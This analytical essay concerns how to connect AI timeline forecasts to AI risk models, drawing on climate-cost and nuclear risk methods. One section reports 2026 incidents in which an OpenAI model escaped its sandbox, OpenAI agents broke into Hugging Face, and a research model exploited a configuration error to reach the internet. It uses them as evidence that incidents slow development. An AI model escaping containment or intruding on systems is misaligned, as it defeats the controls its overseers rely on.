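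A risk modeller could treat the rows of a timeline library as candidates in the same way. This approach would work badly if few of the rows fell in the region that the new evidence favoured. Goudie and colleagues also warn that melding can mislead when the sources of evidence strongly conflict.

The pooled prior is another subjective choice. One option is to multiply the two priors together. If two forecasts are bell curves centred on 2040 with standard deviations of ten years, the result has a standard deviation of about seven years. That would be too narrow if both forecasts relied on the same trend in computing power.

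For AI, a missed milestone or a change in chip prices should probably revise the source model, but a panel's guesses about politics should not. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2022) covers ways to block such feedback more generally. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* covers models joined in a chain, such as a hardware forecast that feeds a timeline model, which then feeds a risk network.

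### The cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Climate economists have built a large-scale coupling of this kind. The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Calculating it takes projections of population and economic growth, a climate model, estimates of damage, and a discount rate for converting future damage to present value. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, ran this whole sequence 10,000 times. Their mean was $185 a tonne, compared with the US government's figure of $51 at the time, and 90% of their results fell between $44 and $413.

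Each run starts with a matched set of paths for population, economic growth and emissions to 2300. To link emissions to growth, the team asked experts what emissions they expected and how their answers would change with economic growth. The run then adds randomly drawn parameters for the climate, sea level and damage.

The discount rate in each run depends on economic growth in that same run:

r = 0.2% + 1.24 × g

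If consumption grows by 1% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $24 today. With 2% growth it counts as only $7, because the people who suffer the damage will be much richer. Earlier official estimates ignored this link between growth and the discount rate, using a constant rate however fast the economy grew. Crop damage is also correlated across regions. Trade links their harvests, so one random number sets the severity of the damage in all 16.

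The higher estimate comes mainly from a lower near-term discount rate, not from these correlations. The lower rate added $105 to an older model's $44, new damage estimates added $21, and all the other changes together added $15. Rennert and colleagues did not measure how much joint sampling contributed by itself. Their 10,000 runs also use only one model, so they do not cover disagreement between models. For example, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which uses the DICE-2023 model, gives $66 a tonne in its baseline run.

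The experts' conditional questions would be the easiest thing for AI forecasters to copy. A survey could ask for the probability of a fast takeoff if AI arrives in 2029, in 2034 and in 2050. The three-date example needs only those three answers and its marginal distribution of dates.

### Grouping the accidents in a nuclear plant

Nuclear risk analysts use a method closer to discrete intervals. They divide their work into three levels, estimating how often accidents damage the reactor core in Level 1, how much radioactive material escapes in Level 2, and the harm to people and land in Level 3. Level 1 can produce thousands of accident sequences, too many to follow individually through Level 2, so they group the sequences into plant damage states, which describe the plant's condition when core damage begins.

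They group accidents by features that affect a release, which may not include the particular valve that started the accident. Reactor pressure, the availability of electric power and the state of the containment cooling all affect a release. Three yes-or-no features like these would give eight groups. Level 1 supplies the frequency of each group, and Level 2 calculates how accidents in that group progress.

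The earlier condition for a lossless coupling also gives a rule for choosing which quantities to export. Once those quantities are known, the remaining details should no longer affect the outcome. In the hardware example, four "arrival states" are enough.

| Arrival state | Probability | Risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, cheap hardware | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Early, expensive hardware | 10% | 20% | 2% |
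| Late, cheap hardware | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Late, expensive hardware | 40% | 10% | 4% |

The total is 28%, which is correct. The table also gives the right answer for a policy that delays AI without changing hardware prices, because the policy moves futures with cheap hardware from the first row to the third.

Grouping doesn't remove correlations that come from shared uncertainty, like the one between the two reactor valves. A modeller of AI risk who is unsure about the productivity of AI research would still have to choose one value for it in each run, and use that value for both the probabilities of the arrival states and the risks within them.

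### Where AI's correlations would come from

Climate economists and nuclear engineers have much better evidence for their correlations. Rennert and colleagues calibrated their sea-level model to records from 1850 to 2017, and reactor analysts have decades of data on equipment failures. With enough observations, statisticians can estimate a copula network directly. *Semiparametric Bayesian structure learning of nonparanormal directed acyclic graphs with local--global shrinkage* (2026) describes one such method, which needs only the ranks of the data and assumes nothing about the shape of each variable's distribution.

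Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so there are no pairs of arrival dates and takeoff lengths to rank. Applying such a method to a million simulated runs would measure very precisely the correlation that the source model's equations imply, but wouldn't test whether that correlation is right. Even its sign can depend on whether the training requirement or the gap is more uncertain, as in the models of takeoff.

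A modeller should therefore treat the correlation as uncertain and, where possible, use more than one source model. Suppose one model gives fast takeoff probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% for the three dates, and another gives 60%, 50% and 40%. The resulting risks are 32.2% and 28.9%, and a library with equal numbers of rows from each model gives 30.6%. A column recording each row's source model would let readers separate the two results and apply their own weights.

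## Do the two models describe the same event and the same world?

A risk modeller can copy every row of a source model intact and still get the wrong answer. The forecasters may have been dating a different kind of AI from the one in the risk network, or assuming that nobody tries to slow development. Checking the correlations won't reveal either problem, so the modeller has to find out which kind of AI and what conditions the forecasters had in mind.

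### A date for one kind of AI, a risk from another

Carlsmith's premises concern APS systems, but most published forecasts give dates for AGI or TAI. The comments appended to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* include notes from a workshop on whether a date for one can be used as a date for another. Researchers disagree about the order in which the three will arrive. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before TAI and perhaps before AGI. Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, expects AGI first, then APS systems, and TAI either at the same time as APS systems or later.

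Both views put APS systems no later than TAI, so under either one, a TAI date such as Cotra's is a late estimate for APS systems. It could be decades late if the forecaster expects TAI in 2050 mainly because factories and hospitals will be slow to adopt AI, since slow adoption wouldn't stop a laboratory from building an APS system long before then.

An AGI date could be too early or too late. The workshop considered a system that matches people at every task requiring less than a minute of thought. Such a system might count as AGI under some definitions yet be unable to plan a takeover. One of the article's authors suggests taking inputs for Carlsmith's first premises from the Direct Approach, a method that estimates when AI could predict what a human expert would write with negligible error. The author grants, however, that inferring a takeover risk from such a system requires many additional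 assumptions.

The modeller can make the difference between the two dates a node of its own:

T_APS = T_AGI + G

G is the gap in years and is negative if APS systems come first. The table applies possible gaps to the three-date example with independent takeoffs. Risk changes linearly between the dates, continues on the same slope before 2029, and stays at 7.5% after 2050.

| Arrival of APS systems | Overall risk |
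|---|---|
| Two years before AGI | 34.9% |
| Same time as AGI | 27.3% |
| Two years after AGI | 23.4% |
| Two years before or after, equally likely | 29.1% |

In the last row the gap averages zero, but the risk is still almost two points higher than with no gap, because the risk curve bends upward.

The gap should also depend on the rest of the run. In a fast takeoff all the milestones come closer together, so a gap that would last five years in a slow takeoff might last a few months. Some source models, such as the AI Futures Model, date several milestones and so provide the gaps between them for each run. The modeller then only has to judge where APS systems fall in that sequence.

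Some futures may have AGI but no APS systems. Workshop participants expected many sceptics to argue for this possibility, and they thought that current AGI models could not easily be adapted to forecast APS. A network can include a branch for such futures. If that branch had a probability of 20% at every date, the risk from APS systems would be a fifth lower than without the branch.

Sarma and colleagues report that framing a survey question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A modeller who takes a date from a survey should make the distribution of G wide enough to allow for that.

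### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns from causes such as government intervention. Its documentation had previously implied that the team adjusted for such slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed no slowdown. A modeller using one of the earlier forecasts therefore could not have known which assumption it was based on.

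The difference matters because risk networks often have their own nodes for regulation, pauses and accidents. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments delay AI by three years, whatever the date would otherwise have been. In the three-date example, the estimated risk then depends on whether the forecast, the network or both include that delay.

| Forecast | Network | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
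| Assumes no slowdown | No slowdown node | 27.3% |
| Assumes no slowdown | Slowdown node | 24.3% |
| Allows for a slowdown | No slowdown node | 24.3% |
| Allows for a slowdown | Slowdown node | 21.7% |

The top row omits the delay and the bottom row counts it twice. Both middle rows give the right total, but only a network with a slowdown node can show what would happen if governments became more likely to act. A forecast that assumes no slowdown is therefore the more useful input, as long as the network includes that node. Most readers want a forecast that accounts for a possible slowdown, which this one doesn't do when used alone.

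A slowdown could be much longer than three years. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Delaying all three dates in the example by ten years would cut the risk from 27.3% to 13.7%, while linking early arrival to fast takeoff changed the risk by about five percentage points.

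This calculation assumes that a year gained through a delay is worth as much as any other year of preparation. It might be worth less if safety researchers had no advanced systems to study in the meantime, or more if the same governments also paid for safety research. In either case, the slowdown node should have an arrow to the readiness of safety methods as well as one to the date.

### When incidents delay the next model

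The chance of a slowdown also depends on what AI systems do. More capable systems can cause more serious incidents, which may lead companies or governments to pause development, and a pause delays the next generation of systems. These effects form a loop, so an acyclic network like MTAIR's cannot include them all if it has only one node for each quantity.

Using a separate copy of each node for each year removes the loop, as it would for AI spending. Capability in 2027 affects incidents in 2027, which affect restrictions in 2028, which in turn affect capability in 2028.

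Suppose that dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year of unrestricted development. The chance that it arrives within three years is then 49%. Now suppose that each year of development without an arrival has a 50% chance of ending in an incident that halts all work for the following year. The chance of arrival within three years falls to 39%. If faster progress also made incidents more likely, pauses would mostly affect the futures in which dangerous AI would otherwise arrive earliest. Very early arrival would become less likely and the late dates would change little, whereas a fixed delay would move every date by the same amount.

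OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is evidence that incidents can slow development. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. A network based on this case would therefore need arrows to restrictions from both incidents and measured capability.

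In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause thus delayed training but also improved security, and in a model like Gan's it would add to the stock of safety knowledge.

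But 11 days is a very short delay when forecasts differ by years, and a network with yearly steps could not represent it. These cases justify including the arrow from incidents to development, though they are weak evidence about how long a pause would last after a worse incident or whether competitors would join it.

Warnings alone may have less effect. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which was reviewing Anthropic's internal data at the time, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The review ended in late October, too soon to tell whether Amodei's appeal would eventually have an effect.

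### How quickly an input goes out of date

In 2020, Cotra's best-guess median for transformative AI was about 2050. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Cotra argued that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is a conditional claim about a different milestone, so it doesn't replace her median. Still, a risk model that uses 2050 as "Cotra's forecast" relies on a view she held before most of the relevant evidence existed.

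The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder earlier by more than a year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the team's timelines slightly further.

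Another revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. A company would choose such a system over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post of his quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

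The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lifland and colleagues summarise it, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

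A modeller could update 10,000 saved runs from Kokotajlo's August model by keeping only those that matched the new estimate, but fewer than 400 would have a speedup of 1.7 or more. When Lifland and colleagues filtered their model's runs to match a 1.7-fold speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the runs also had to match an estimate of 1.2 for May, because this implied slower growth in the speedup. When so few runs fit the evidence, the model's equations may be wrong, and filtering can't correct them. The team looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

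The table shows how much the risk models' results would have changed if somebody had replaced an old forecast with near-certain arrival in 2027 and kept every other number the same.

| Risk model | Timeline input | Effect on its risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | Probability of APS systems by 2070 | Rises from 5.1% to at most 7.9% |
| Pilditch's network | Probabilities of feasibility and design by 2070 | Rises from about 1.6% to at most 3.7% |
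| McAleese's line | Date of superintelligence | Rises from 22% for 2050 to 45% for 2027 |
| Gan's takeoff model | Length of takeoff, with no date | No change unless takeoff length changes |
| Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models | Benchmark level, with no date | No change until someone enters a new level |
| MTAIR | Distribution of dates | Would change, but the team published no overall probability |

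Only McAleese's estimate changes much. Carlsmith's barely changes because his other premises still assume decades of research, so the small change is not evidence that the conclusion is robust.

Gan's model doesn't need a date, but the November forecasts may affect its takeoff length. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If that happened, the takeoff would probably be shorter than Gan's 18 months.

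Sarma and colleagues recommend tying reassessments to observable events, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. A risk model could list such events and the forecast's date beside each input, so that users know when to stop relying on the forecast.

### Several forecasts from the same evidence

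Combining several source models seems like a good protection against errors in any one of them. How well it works depends on whether they make the same errors. If n forecasts each have an error with standard deviation σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors in three forecasts each have a standard deviation of three years and are independent, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 1.7 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, that figure rises to 2.7 years, hardly better than a single forecast. With the same correlation, averaging a hundred forecasts would only reduce it to 2.5 years.

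The AI Futures Project's August update forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating three trends: the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident.

But the methods were not very independent. They estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder in different ways, but all three use the same model of how quickly effective compute grows. The same people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while doing so, though they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Kokotajlo also set one parameter partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher. METR's report three months later showed faster progress than even the fastest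 version of the model had predicted, so the agreement between the methods had given little protection against a shared error.

The team combined the methods as a weighted mixture, which does not narrow the distribution the way averaging the dates would. Kokotajlo added the extra confidence himself when he adjusted the result afterwards. His colleague Brendan Halstead instead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and reduced it to 60%.

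The November revisions also share a source, METR's report. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it moved many people towards shorter timelines. Lifland and colleagues call it their single biggest source of evidence, and Cotra's post discusses it. Averaging these forecasts as if they were independent would count the report more than once. Outsiders can't fully check the report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

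One remedy is to make Anthropic's true rate of progress a node, with a distribution based on METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Each run would draw one value and use it in every source model that relies on the report. In a run that draws 1.3, all of those models' forecasts would shift later.

Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent methods, and argue that their common shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. They add that all the methods share significant limitations. Their independence is doubtful, because forecasters read one another. Carlsmith's 65%, for example, drew on a compute-based model, a forecasting platform and an expert survey. Pooling his number with those three sources would count each source twice.

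### Are the inputs too unreliable to connect?

If the forecasts are this unstable, coupling the models carefully may seem pointless. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* quotes superforecasters who doubted that the field has any real experts, and one who suspected that most revisions during their forecasting tournament were "the blind leading the blind". It also notes that two experts may give 15% and 80% for the same proposition. Compared with a gap that large, a five-point error from a missing correlation may hardly matter.

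The workshop's participants thought general reasons for doubt, such as the poor record of long-range technology forecasts, should count for more. They suggested giving these "outside view" arguments the same weight as the estimate built on Carlsmith's premises. With equal weights, if a new timeline changes that estimate, the final figure changes by half as much.

However, removing the forecast from a network only hides the network's assumptions about time, like the one in Carlsmith's premise about alignment. If the forecast is an explicit input, someone who distrusts it can replace it and see how much the answer changes.

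The MTAIR team also argues that explicit models help people with opposing views identify what they disagree about. Its example is a dispute over what to do with oil platforms off Santa Barbara, which had deadlocked environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies for decades. After a model focused the discussion on particular assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan, which California then made law. The case is evidence that a model can help people agree, but not that its numbers are right. The organisations also had real platforms to study, which is not yet possible with an AI takeover.

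Explicit links can also show which input most needs attention. In the three-date example, a ten-year policy delay changes the risk by about 14 points, a two-year error in the definition by up to eight, and the correlation between date and takeoff speed by five. These figures are invented, but a modeller who found the same ordering in a real network should establish which event the forecast dates and which policy assumptions it depends on before spending weeks choosing a copula to model the correlation.
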